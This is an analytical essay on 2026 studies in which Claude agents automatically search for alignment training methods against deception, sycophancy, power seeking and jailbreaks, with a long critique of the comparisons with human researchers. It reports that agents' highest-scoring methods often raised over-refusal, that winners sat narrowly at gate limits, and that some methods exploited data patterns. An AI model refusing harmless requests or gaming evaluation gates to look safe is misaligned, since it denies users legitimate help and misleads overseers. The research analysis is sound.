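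In the first edition, Chen and colleagues wrote that the methods worked while "preserving general capability", but later changed this to "largely preserving". Anthropic's summary said that Claude's fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", which is more than the evidence supports. A developer would have to decide whether, for example, a large reduction in deception is worth a ten-point loss in instruction-following. The headroom figure doesn't include that loss, because the gate only passes or fails a method.

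### Ten dimensions at once

In the main experiment, each team saw only the benchmarks for the failure it was trying to fix, so a fix could have made the model worse in some other way without affecting the score. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two more searches that scored ten safety dimensions together, using the much larger models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each search ran twelve agents for seven days, with eight GPUs per agent.

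The ten dimensions in the joint runs partly overlap with the ten failures in the main experiment. Both lists include deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. The joint runs added subjects such as self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance, and left out prompt injection, reward hacking, power seeking and privacy.

The team scored each attempt on ten dimensions using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model holds multi-turn conversations with another to elicit misbehavior, and a judge model scores the result. Each attempt went through 548 conversations, which the judge rated on every dimension from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. Covering the ten dimensions with benchmarks would have taken 30 to 50 tests per attempt.

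The team also changed the formula. With ten dimensions, a plain geometric mean would be zero whenever a single one failed to improve. The new score is

score = (k / 10) × (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

where k is the number of dimensions that improved and each c is the share of headroom closed on one of them. Improving all ten by 20% gives a score of 20, in percentage terms, and so does improving five of them by 40%. Closing 90% on one dimension and nothing on the others gives only 9.

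Under this formula, a very small improvement can lower the score. If nine dimensions stand at 50% and the tenth at zero, the score is 45. Raising the tenth to 0.1% lowers the score to about 27, and the tenth has to reach about 17% to bring the score back to 45. Agents therefore had little reason to work on the hardest dimension. The best passing attempt on the 32B model closed only 9.4% of the headroom on harmful uplift (help with causing harm). Without any improvement there, its score would have been 21.4 instead of 21.6.

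| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts scored | 340 | 227 |
| Attempts that passed every gate | 267 | 137 |
| Best passing score | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Best rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |
| Average Petri score before training | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Average Petri score of the best passing attempt | 4.92 | 4.30 |

All ten dimensions improved on both models, and repairing one usually did not make another worse. On the 72B model, 141 of the 227 attempts improved all ten. Harmful uplift got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 attempts on the 32B model, but the losses were rarely statistically significant.

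The models were still far from safe. The search lowered the average Petri score from 6.20 to 4.92, about a quarter of the way to the best possible score of 1. On the 72B model, it went about 40% of the way. More time with the same approach might not have helped much, because the best 72B attempt came on the third day and 112 further attempts failed to beat it.

### Safer by refusing more

Models could make larger gains by refusing more, since a model that turns down every request looks very safe in an audit. The joint runs therefore had a gate for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. The judge also rated over-refusal from 1 to 10, and an attempt failed if its score was clearly above the untrained model's. Other gates rejected models that produced babble, showed signs of recognizing the audit as a test, or got significantly worse on any dimension.

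The over-refusal gate accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the 32B model and contributed to 84 of the 90 on the 72B model. The highest-scoring attempt on the 32B model, at 48.02, beat the best passing attempt on nine of the ten dimensions. It closed 43% of the headroom on harmful uplift, for example, while the best passing attempt closed 9%. But the highest-scoring attempt's average over-refusal score was 1.87, compared with 1.01 for the untrained model. An average of 1.87 would result if about one conversation in ten received the worst possible rating and the rest received the best.

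Both winning attempts barely passed this gate. The 32B winner had an over-refusal score of 1.047, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 1.024, exactly the limit. The 72B winner cleared its limit by 0.001. Such narrow margins are expected when agents search for the highest score that a gate allows, and they suggest that both winners refuse slightly more than the models they started from. The gate may also miss some over-refusal, because the judge looked for it in the same adversarial conversations that tested safety, which probably contain few of the ordinary requests that users would be annoyed to see refused.

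The same thing happened on a smaller scale with jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues ran three extra teams on Phi-4-mini, each with a single benchmark to improve. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the methods that failed an over-refusal gate closed 80.1% of the headroom, against 28.6% for the methods that passed. The worst method from any of the three teams left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests, where the gate required 58%. A jailbreak safety score therefore means little without a check on whether the model also refuses harmless requests.

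There is some evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In ReSI, the system that Zheng and colleagues compared with A3, an agent running GPT-4o chooses from a list of attacks, training methods and data mixtures. When a candidate refuses too many harmless requests, ReSI adds pairs of harmful and benign prompts, an idea taken from A3. On the model where A3 had cut the success rate of standard jailbreaks from 85% to 20%, ReSI cut it to 2.6%. The share of harmless requests answered rose by two to three points on two of the four models and fell by 2.8 points on the other two. However, ReSI only targeted jailbreaks, and nobody has yet shown the same result for ten dimensions together.

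## What do the agents propose, and is any of it new?

The agents' best methods mostly combine previously published techniques, with refinements the agents found by testing. People can still follow how the methods work. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the April agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with those solutions would have.

### Three ways to learn from an unreliable teacher

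Three of the April agents' methods for judging chat replies use what the student has already learned to choose which of the teacher's labels to rely on.

One method reached a PGR of 0.93 by relying on the fact that the better reply should win whichever reply comes first. It begins with a consistency probe, a simple classifier that reads the student's internal activations. The method shows the student each pair of replies in both orders and looks for a pattern in the activations that reverses when the replies swap places. Finding this pattern requires no labels, but the pattern alone doesn't show which side means "better", so the method chooses the interpretation that agrees with the teacher on most pairs.

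The program gives a pair a high weight if the probe and the teacher agree on it, and a very low weight if they disagree, because at least one of them is wrong. The student trains for one pass on examples sampled by weight.

After that, an evolution strategy adjusts the student by trial and error. The program makes a small random change to the student's parameters, tries the opposite change as well, and moves toward whichever does better on this score:

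score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and q is its probability that reply B is better when B comes first. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 prefers A both times and scores 0.8, while one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.9 prefers whichever reply comes first and scores 0.16. The score uses no labels, so a student that confidently chose the worse reply every time would score just as well. The earlier training on the teacher's labels has to teach the student to prefer the better reply. The program repeats this process with 16 random seeds and combines the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

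Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right. It first asks the untrained student about each pair in several ways, for example with three wordings and both orders. The average answer gives a starting estimate of which reply is better. The program then fits a model of the teacher's errors, in which the error rate depends on things like the teacher's confidence and whether the student agrees. Bayes' rule combines the two:

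P(A is better | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | A is better) × P(A is better)

As an illustration, suppose the student puts the chance that A is better at 70%, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on pairs like this one, the chance falls to about 21%. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, it falls only to about 66%. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the raw labels. Its new predictions then improve the model of the teacher's errors, and the program runs this cycle twice.

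The third method, overlap density, scored 0.75. It keeps half of the training examples and discards the rest. It ranks them on four measures, the first three of which use the student's embeddings (the lists of numbers by which it represents each text):

- whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding
- whether the examples with the most similar embeddings have the same label
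- whether the example has many close neighbors
- whether the teacher was moderately sure of its label, ideally about 89% sure

The first two measures should remove labels that look random to the student, but they would not remove a systematic mistake that the student could learn to predict. The last measure, overlap density, is less obvious. It gives lower scores to the labels that the teacher was surest of, on the theory that extreme confidence comes from a shortcut, whereas one of the human researchers' baselines kept those labels.

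Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, and give overlap density as an example of an "alien" one. These are their impressions, which they don't test against earlier work. Consistency probes, evolution strategies and models of noisy labels were established tools before 2026, and the term "overlap density" comes from earlier research on weak-to-strong training. The agents may have combined these ideas in a new way.

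Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and they suggest training the agents to be easier to follow. Steadily more complicated methods would be an early warning. In April, complexity rose along with PGR at first, then leveled off while PGR kept rising. In August, complexity rose during the search on all ten failures, but the added complexity doesn't seem to explain the better scores. The link between complexity and score weakened or reversed when Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a search.

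### A person and an agent on the same problem

For deception, Chen and colleagues published the best human idea and the best agent method side by side, both for Gemma-2-2B. The human and the agent both propose recording the model's answer to a plain question and training it to give the same answer under pressure. Both cite the same 2024 paper on this kind of training, though the agent gets its title wrong. The human also cites an experiment in which similar training had already made the same Gemma model less sycophantic.

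The two proposals differ in their refinements:

| | Human idea | Agent method |
|---|---|---|
| Facts used | Science questions that the model reliably answers correctly | General questions, plus fixed lists of capitals, currencies and similar facts |
| Focus of the training | Prompts on which the model gave in when tested | Pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true |
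| Answers to learn | The model's own, written under a temporary instruction to be honest | The model's own, with a short correction in front if the planted statement is false |
| Training examples | About 1,000 | About 2,000 to 2,600 |

In one of the agent's pairs, the model is trained on a prompt claiming that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and learns to correct the claim before continuing. It also learns to continue without a correction when the same prompt names Canberra instead, so it can't succeed by contradicting every prompt.

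The human researcher had the same concern and included prompts in which the pressure pushes toward the truth, so the agent's pairs are a stricter version of a safeguard that the human idea also has. But the human idea avoids using up a short training run on prompts that the model already handles well.

The agents' method closed 82% of the safety headroom, more than the human researcher's idea did. But the agents had tested and revised many methods by then, while the researcher had to write the whole proposal without running an experiment. The two methods also differ in several ways, so we can't tell from their scores which refinement mattered.

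### Most proposals followed the literature

The agents stayed close to published work, so it isn't surprising that one of them arrived at the same remedy as a person. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization (mostly DPO), which trains a model to favor one reply over another.

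Of the 1,601 proposals that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example answers, and 28% on preference optimization. Reinforcement learning was rare because the training limit was short.

The agents changed methods in response to their scores. On the tasks about jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they mostly used supervised fine-tuning at first, then switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it performed better.

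Some of this convergence comes from the setup. The agents shared a literature survey and a leaderboard, so the easiest way to improve was to build on the leading method. Different starting points didn't prevent convergence. When five agents each began with a different human idea for fixing jailbreaks, their proposals had an entropy of 1.9 bits at first, against 1.5 bits for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the search, every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when 92% of proposals belong to one family of methods and the rest to another.

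### The training objective mattered more than the data

Following the literature didn't mean copying it. The 2023 technique for sycophancy fine-tunes a model on examples built from templates, and that approach did poorly here on its own. Chen and colleagues ran three more sycophancy searches in which they limited what the agents could change, and compared them with the original search:

| What the agents could use | Best share of headroom closed |
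|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns which word comes next in the example answer. With the KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), it also learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to every possible next word. If the frozen copy sees the question without the user's pressure, the model learns to respond as if the pressure weren't there.

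Adding this one term closed about two thirds of the distance between the 4.5% and 26.4% results. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. In the unrestricted search, 74% of the methods used steering, typically to push the frozen copy away from sycophantic answers to make it a better model to learn from.

The best method using supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data closed 37% of the headroom on flattering feedback but only 1.1% on social sycophancy. The best unrestricted method closed 67.7% on flattering feedback and 33.3% on social sycophancy. The overall score is a geometric mean, which one very low result pulls down sharply, so part of the large difference between the searches comes from the scoring formula.

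Each search also ran only once, and chance can move results on this task by several points, so the difference between 4.5% and 6.0% could easily be chance. The 14-point gain from the KL term is more convincing, but it covers one failure in one small model, and the team didn't check these methods on the held-out benchmark.

Adding data also doesn't seem to have improved scores in general. On seven of the ten failures, the number of training examples had almost no correlation with the score. The one clear exception was power seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530. The methods differed in other ways too, so these comparisons don't show what would happen if someone added data to a method and changed nothing else.

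### Novelty according to AI judges

To measure novelty, Chen and colleagues had three Claude models with web search rate each idea on two scales from 1 to 100. One scale measures how much the idea differs from earlier work, and the other measures how unlikely a researcher would be to think of it. Scores from 21 to 40 mean a minor variation on known methods or an obvious combination of them. Scores from 41 to 60 mean a less obvious adaptation, and Chen and colleagues told the judges that most solid incremental research falls in this range.

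| Novelty score | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Agents' winning method | 39 | 42 |
| Agents' winning method with a novelty filter | 64 | 66 |

The winning methods from the agents' ordinary search were thus about as novel as the human ideas, and neither set was very novel. For the last row, the team repeated the search but let an agent train a method only if a judge rated it above 60 for surprise. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

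The filter shows that agents can produce ideas that a Claude model rates as unusual, but it is weaker evidence that the ideas are new. An agent that can keep revising a proposal until it passes may learn what the judge rates highly, and the filter used one of the three models that gave the final ratings. All three also belong to the same family as the agents, so they may miss the same prior work.

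More novel methods were not reliably safer. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one on sycophancy and about equally well on power seeking. In the Petri audits, however, the novel method for reducing power seeking produced a much safer model than the ordinary method did, while the novel method for reducing sycophancy produced a model that was worse than the ordinary method's and barely safer than the untrained model. There was only one filtered search for each failure, so it's impossible to tell how much of this is chance.

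### How AI research ideas hold up when people try them

Even human experts' ratings of untested ideas can be misleading. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and an AI agent had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and expert reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

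Before anyone tried the ideas, those from AI had a higher average rating than those from humans, 5.4 out of 10 against 4.6. After people tried them, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. Expected effectiveness ratings also fell for the AI ideas, from 6.0 to 4.1, but stayed at 4.8 for the human ideas.

The larger fall for AI ideas is statistically significant. The final human lead is significant on most measures if every review counts separately, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas in general. If each idea counts once, the lead is not significant.

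Si and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the fact that reviewers of an untested idea often assumed it would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see weak results and missing comparisons. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is much older than the models in the 2026 studies, and they covered only ways of prompting language models. The size of the gap may therefore be out of date. The August agents also test every method they submit for scoring, so a persuasive idea that doesn't work gets a low score. But the novelty judges didn't consider whether the ideas worked, so a high novelty score doesn't show that a method is useful.

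Newer evidence also suggests that AI ideas cover a narrow range. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the ideas in 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences with ideas from nine language models. For each paper, they gave the models the titles and abstracts of several earlier papers that had probably inspired it and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

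The comparison somewhat favors the humans. Their ideas came from finished papers by thousands of authors, while each model had to produce an idea from a few abstracts without running any experiments. An AI model also sorted the ideas into categories, although it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. Still, the pattern fits both 2026 alignment studies, where the agents' methods combined known techniques and some of the combinations worked well.

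### Can cheap trials replace research taste?

Wen and colleagues doubt that research needs much taste and suggest that diversity may be enough. As an example, they write that the kind of method that scored 0.78 sounds elegant but might do worse than simply training a model on its own outputs.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that expert taste is unreliable. The researchers who led the April and August studies both worked on it. The team showed 25 experts descriptions of two competing ideas and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 difficult pairs, the majority vote of five experts was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised accuracy to 60%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and couldn't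 run a quick test, so this measures first impressions more than the judgment they would use in a long project.

Language models can learn to make these predictions. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching papers. It was then right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without fine-tuning, leading models did no better than guessing. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the fine-tuned system scored 63.6%, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

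Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) reached 77.1% in a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, using a model with only eight billion parameters. GPT-5 reached 61.1%. They left out pairs with very similar results, and their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it was easier than predicting future research. Both studies suggest that at least part of taste is a skill models can learn from past results.

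The value of this skill depends on how many ideas a team can try. Suppose one idea in 50 works. A team that tries 150 unrelated ideas has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 18% for a team that tries ten. If a forecaster first compares ideas in pairs and picks the better one 77% of the time, and the team tries only the winners, the chance of success rises from 95% to 99% with 150 trials and from 18% to 27% with ten.

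The August agents made around 150 scored attempts per failure, so in this simple model they had little need for taste. But 98% of proposals used variations of one technique, so the attempts tested a much narrower range of approaches than 150 separate ideas would have. If that technique hadn't worked, most of the attempts would have failed for the same reason.

Diversity doesn't fully explain the agents' success either. Different starting directions helped the April agents, but the August agents' scores didn't depend on how widely they searched. In both studies, the agents got quick feedback, which let them drop a weak method or repair a promising one within hours. For example, they switched to preference optimization on jailbreaks without having to know in advance that it would work better.

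That kind of feedback takes a lot of time to get in other research. The 43 projects in the study by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours of expert work, at 103 hours per idea. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem in alignment, because some failures may only appear when an AI system works on a task for days. For those cases, they propose training models to forecast which methods will work, so that agents can choose what to test.

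## How fair are the comparisons with human researchers?

Neither 2026 study gave people and agents the same task under the same conditions. In the April study, the human researchers could run experiments but only tuned known methods, and the agents then started from the humans' code. In the August study, the human researchers could propose any method within the rules but couldn't test it.

| | April humans | April agents | August humans | August agents |
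|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two of the study's authors | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | 28 recruited safety researchers | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 per failure |
| Time | Seven days | Five days (800 agent-hours) | Up to eight hours per idea | Up to 48 hours per failure |
| Starting point | Four published methods | The humans' working code | Rules, benchmark lists and worked examples | Literature survey, benchmark names and starting scores |
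| Experiments | Yes | Yes | None | Roughly 150 scored methods per failure |
| Access to scores | Number of checks not reported | Unlimited | None | After every method |
| Reported cost | None | About $18,000, including training | $150 per hour | About $4 per agent-hour |

### The April baseline was a starting point

Anthropic's graph of the April search places the human result at hour zero, and the agents' scores climb from there. Nobody gave a second group of people the same code and another five days. The agents also worked for 800 hours, about seven times the two researchers' combined 112 hours, assuming the researchers worked eight-hour days.

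The restriction to published methods probably matters more than the hours. For instance, the agents' method that scored 0.68 combines two of the humans' baselines, training on the confident labels first and then on all the labels. A researcher who was free to combine the two could have tried this in a day. The right combination is easy to pick out in hindsight, and a person might have tried many others first. Still, if such a small change can triple the score, 0.23 is a poor estimate of what people could achieve on this problem.

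The two researchers also co-wrote the study, so they set the baseline that their own system had to beat. Researchers often tune a baseline less thoroughly than their own method, even when they mean to be fair. But the team knew the problem well. Two of its five members, Kirchner and Leike, had worked on the 2023 paper that introduced it, although Wen and colleagues don't say which two members did the tuning.

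A stronger human baseline would probably shrink the April gap a lot, but whether it would close the gap is unknown. Even the agents without assigned directions scored almost three times as high as the humans.

### Twenty-eight researchers and thirty untested ideas

The August study has a broader human baseline. Chen and colleagues collected it through Surge AI, a company that recruits people to produce and check data for AI developers. The 28 researchers came from a pool of experts whose identities and backgrounds had already been verified. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures.

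Each researcher picked the failure they were most confident they could reduce. They had up to eight hours per idea to fill in a web form with a training objective, the data sources and a procedure for generating the data. They worked under the same rules as the agents. AI assistants could help them find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. Automated checks looked for missing parts, missing citations and unoriginal work. A second expert then reviewed each submission and could approve it, fix it, ask for changes or reject it. If the reviewer rejected it, the slot went to someone else.

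Researchers could each submit up to three ideas, but 28 people submitted 30 in total, so nearly all of them submitted one. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Seven were for jailbreaks, and six researchers submitted ideas for deception, which leaves an average of three or four for each of the other five failures covered.

The team implemented each idea and trained the target model with three random seeds. On all seven failures, the best agent method closed more of the safety headroom than the best human idea. The agents' score is inflated because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, whereas the human score is the highest of about four.

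The human researchers chose which failure to work on, an advantage the agents didn't have. Their main disadvantage was that they never learned whether their ideas worked. An agent's first attempt is also untested, so a like-for-like comparison would set the 30 human ideas against the first method from each agent run. Chen and colleagues compare typical agent ideas with human ones for novelty, but they use the agents' best methods when they compare results.

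The 28 people may also not be the strongest in the field. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at the leading AI companies may have more incentive, resources and time to develop good ideas. Eight hours is a short time to invent a training method, and some people may have spent less, since that was only the upper limit.

### Why so many human ideas scored zero

On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability gate scored above zero. The scoring formula makes zeros common for any untested method, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean the idea was useless.

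An idea scores zero overall unless it improves on every benchmark. An agent whose method scores zero also sees its result on each benchmark and can use these results to decide which one to work on next, but if the human researcher's idea scores zero, that score is final.

A rough calculation shows how harsh this scoring is. Suppose an untested idea has an independent 60% chance of improving each of three benchmarks. It then has only a 22% chance of improving all three, which it must do to score above zero. If a failure has four such ideas, all four score zero 38% of the time, which is close to three failures in seven. This doesn't estimate how good the human ideas were, because real benchmarks for the same failure aren't independent and some failures have four or five of them. But it shows that ideas could improve most of the benchmarks and still produce this many zeros.

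Some of the human ideas made the model safer but still scored zero, because they damaged its general abilities and so failed the capability gate. A researcher who saw this happen could train more gently or mix in more ordinary examples. The agents took similar precautions in 63% of their methods, which included either ordinary instruction data or a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

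The formula also affected what people proposed. The researcher who proposed the best human idea for deception avoided preference optimization because it had sometimes backfired on small datasets, and a worse result on a single benchmark would have reduced the total to zero. That was sensible for someone with one attempt, but an agent could try the riskier method and drop it if it failed.

### The deception figures

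Deception is the failure for which Anthropic publishes the most detailed human comparison. Anthropic's summary contains four figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 82% | Headroom closed by the best method in one agent search, after more than 150 attempts |
| 85% | The agents' average across several searches |
| 20% | The average for ideas from six human researchers |
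| "20% better" | The best agent method compared with the best human idea |

The most prominent comparison sets the agents' winning methods, which recovered an average of 85% of the performance gap, against all the human ideas, including the bad ones, which averaged 20%. This favors the agents, because each winning method was chosen from a large number of attempts. Averaging every method the agents tried would give a figure lower than 85%.

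The "20% better" claim compares the agents' best result with the best human idea, and it implies a much smaller difference. Anthropic doesn't say whether it means 20 percent or 20 percentage points. If it means percent, the best human idea closed about 68% of the headroom measured against the 82% run, or 71% against the 85% average. If it means percentage points, the human figure is 62% or 65%. On any of these readings, one researcher achieved most of the agents' gain without running an experiment.

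These readings also fit the average. If six ideas averaged 20% and the best one closed between 62% and 71% of the gap, the other five averaged only about 10% to 12%. So the human results for deception probably consist of one very good idea and several that did little or scored zero. The average is a better measure of how often an untested idea works than of what a good researcher can propose.

The agents' best method was still better, so none of this reverses the result. But someone who reads only the chart would think that people had made almost no progress on the problem, even though one of them had proposed a method that works nearly as well as the agents' best and uses the same core idea.

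### How long the agents took to catch up

Chen and colleagues report that the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. That average covers all seven failures, including the three for which no human idea had a valid score above zero. On those three, the agents only had to produce one valid method that scored above zero, or beat a human idea that had failed the capability gate.

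The agents needed an average of 8.6 hours on the four failures with a valid human score. Combined with the average for all seven failures, this implies about 3.5 hours for the other three. The 8.6-hour average better measures how long the agents take to overtake a working human idea.

These appear to be elapsed hours for a whole team, because the study plots each team's best result over time and describes the agents as overtaking people "typically within one working day". With five agents working in parallel, 6.4 hours is 32 agent-hours and 8.6 hours is 43. The count also starts when the agents begin proposing methods, after other agents have surveyed the literature, whereas the human researchers' eight hours included their reading.

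The human side needs the same adjustment, because the best human idea for each failure was the best of several. People produced thirty ideas and spent up to eight hours on each, which is at most 240 hours in total, or about 34 hours per failure. The agents had worked for about the same total time when they pulled ahead. They spent much of their time training and scoring models, which the people could not do.

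At a steady pace, a team that scores 150 methods in 48 hours gets through about 27 during the 8.6-hour delay. So on these four failures, the best human idea was probably better than the agents' first couple of dozen attempts, and the agents won because they could keep trying. Beating that many attempts is a good result for an untested proposal, even one that was the best of about four.

### What the hourly costs leave out

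The August study compares its cost of $4 per agent-hour with the $150 per hour it paid the human researchers, which is about 38 times as much. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the two rates aren't directly comparable because the $4 leaves out costs such as the GPUs for training.

The April figure of $22 per agent-hour includes both model usage and training, so it gives some idea of how much this matters. At that rate, the ratio falls from 38 to about seven. The April agents used a different model and longer training runs, so $22 may be too high for August, but the true figure is certainly above $4.

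The $150 is also incomplete because it covers only what the researchers were paid. It leaves out Surge AI's own charges and the work of turning each written proposal into a trained model. Neither rate includes the time people spent choosing and checking the benchmarks that both sides relied on.

Cost per hour also ignores how many hours each side used. The human ideas cost at most $36,000 in pay, or around $5,100 per failure. A team of five agents working for the full 48 hours costs $960 at the August rate and about $5,300 at the April rate, which is close to the human cost per failure. The agents are still better value on this task, because a search produces a trained and tested model, while the researchers were paid for proposals. But the saving is much smaller than one would expect from the hourly rates.

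For April, Anthropic gives no cost for the human work. If the two researchers had worked a total of 112 hours at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800, close to the $18,000 cost of the agents' search.

### Did human ideas help the agents?

The August agents did about as well choosing their own direction as starting from one of the human proposals, in 30 runs of each kind on the same seven failures. Agents given a human proposal had to implement it first, but they could add other techniques and could abandon the proposal if another approach was clearly better after a fair trial.

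In the separate experiment on jailbreaks, seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished with the highest average, but the differences were within the margin of error throughout the search.

Chen and colleagues suggest from these results that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers". That conclusion is reasonable for one narrow kind of guidance, a written proposal given at the start, but it doesn't cover most of what a supervisor does. Nobody tested whether agents do better when an expert reads the results halfway through, notices that they are stuck on one technique and tells them to try something else.

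The 30 starting ideas also varied in quality. At least some scored zero when the team tested them, and the agents had to build each one before moving on. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a typical untested idea. Starting from the best human idea for deception, for example, might help more. Thirty runs over seven failures also gives only about four runs of each kind per failure, too few to detect a modest benefit on any one failure.

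Even the runs without a human proposal had access to human ideas, because every team began with the same survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably written by people. The experiment therefore tests whether agents who have read the literature benefit from one more proposal. As Chen and colleagues say, it does not test whether human ideas help. Many of the human proposals drew on the same papers, so it isn't surprising that they added little.

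### What happens with equal time

An older experiment shows how much the time limit can affect whether humans or AI agents score higher. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) in 2024. It contains seven open-ended tasks in machine learning engineering, such as making GPU code run faster. METR had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts and compared them with AI agents on the same tasks. For longer time budgets, METR counted the best of several separate attempts.

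| Total time per task | Who scored higher |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents, with four times the human score |
| 8 hours | Humans, narrowly |
| 32 hours | Humans, with twice the score of the best agent |

The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, but they gained less from extra time. They would have looked far better than people in a study that stopped after two hours, but worse in one that ran for 32 hours.

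The experts in RE-Bench could run experiments, and 82% of their attempts scored above zero. The August researchers also had eight hours but no experiments, and on three failures none of their ideas had a valid score above zero. The tasks and scoring rules are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the view that the August researchers lacked testing more than talent.

The 2024 ranking is out of date. METR's best agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are much weaker than the models in the 2026 studies. Newer agents also seem to make better use of long searches. In the April study, the agents' scores kept rising late in the 800 hours, and in one of the week-long searches in the August study, the agents found their best valid method only 15 hours before the end. Agents in both studies could read each other's findings, whereas separate attempts in RE-Bench could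 not build on one another.

Neither 2026 study measured how people improve with time. The April study reports one human score after seven days, and the August study reports scores for ideas that nobody revised, so readers cannot tell whether people would have caught up, fallen further behind or stopped improving. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have given people and current agents equal time on the same alignment task and tracked the progress of both.

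The August researchers had at most 240 hours in total, spread over seven failures. In a full search, five agents work for 48 hours each, also 240 hours in total, on a single failure. For the same pay, Chen and colleagues could have had five researchers work on one failure for 48 hours each, about six working days, with the same GPUs and scorer as the agents. They would have learned about fewer failures but had a direct comparison on one.

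### A division of labor

Because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas, Chen and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as evidence for a division of labor, not as a fair contest. In this division, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods at a scale people can't match, and people then refine what the agents find. The summary at the top of the first edition says the human researchers developed "methods". The later edition makes the limitation more visible by changing this to "one-shot methods".

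The evidence for the middle part of this arrangement is good. Agents can test many more methods than a person can, and they found better ones. The last part is untested, because no one in either study tried to improve an agent's winning method by hand. In the closest experiment, agents refined human ideas instead, and there was no benefit from the human contribution. People may still be able to improve the winning methods, for instance by repairing the loss in instruction-following that came with them.

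## Do the agents' methods work outside the setting where they were found?

The agents' scores come from small models and from tests that the agents could try repeatedly. A developer would want the methods to work on other data and on much larger models. The April methods transferred unevenly, and the one that Anthropic tried on a production model had no measurable effect. The August methods transferred better, though many of the new tests were similar to the original ones.

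### From chat to math and code

Wen and colleagues held out the math and coding tasks to test whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere. On both tasks, they tried two methods that the agents had developed on chat preference. They could tune settings but could not add or remove any part of a method.

The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. Anthropic points out in its summary that 0.47 is still double the human baseline on code. The second method reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code.

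The second method failed on code because it relies heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions (the answers it gives before any training), which are much weaker on code than on math. Whether a method like this works on a new task depends on what the student already knows about that task, even though nothing in the method is specific to chat or math.

A test on a new task can also catch problems that the agents' usual test would miss. The test behind the 0.97 on chat already includes examples from different sources than the training data. But on math and coding, Wen and colleagues saw methods exploit patterns in the data and still score well on such examples, presumably because the same patterns appear there. They recommend letting agents develop methods on several datasets at once, then testing those methods on new datasets.

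Two methods are too few to say how often transfer succeeds. Tuning on the new tasks may also have helped, and a developer without correct labels would find tuning harder.

### No measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system and a dataset of preferences about how helpful chat replies are. The best configuration improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

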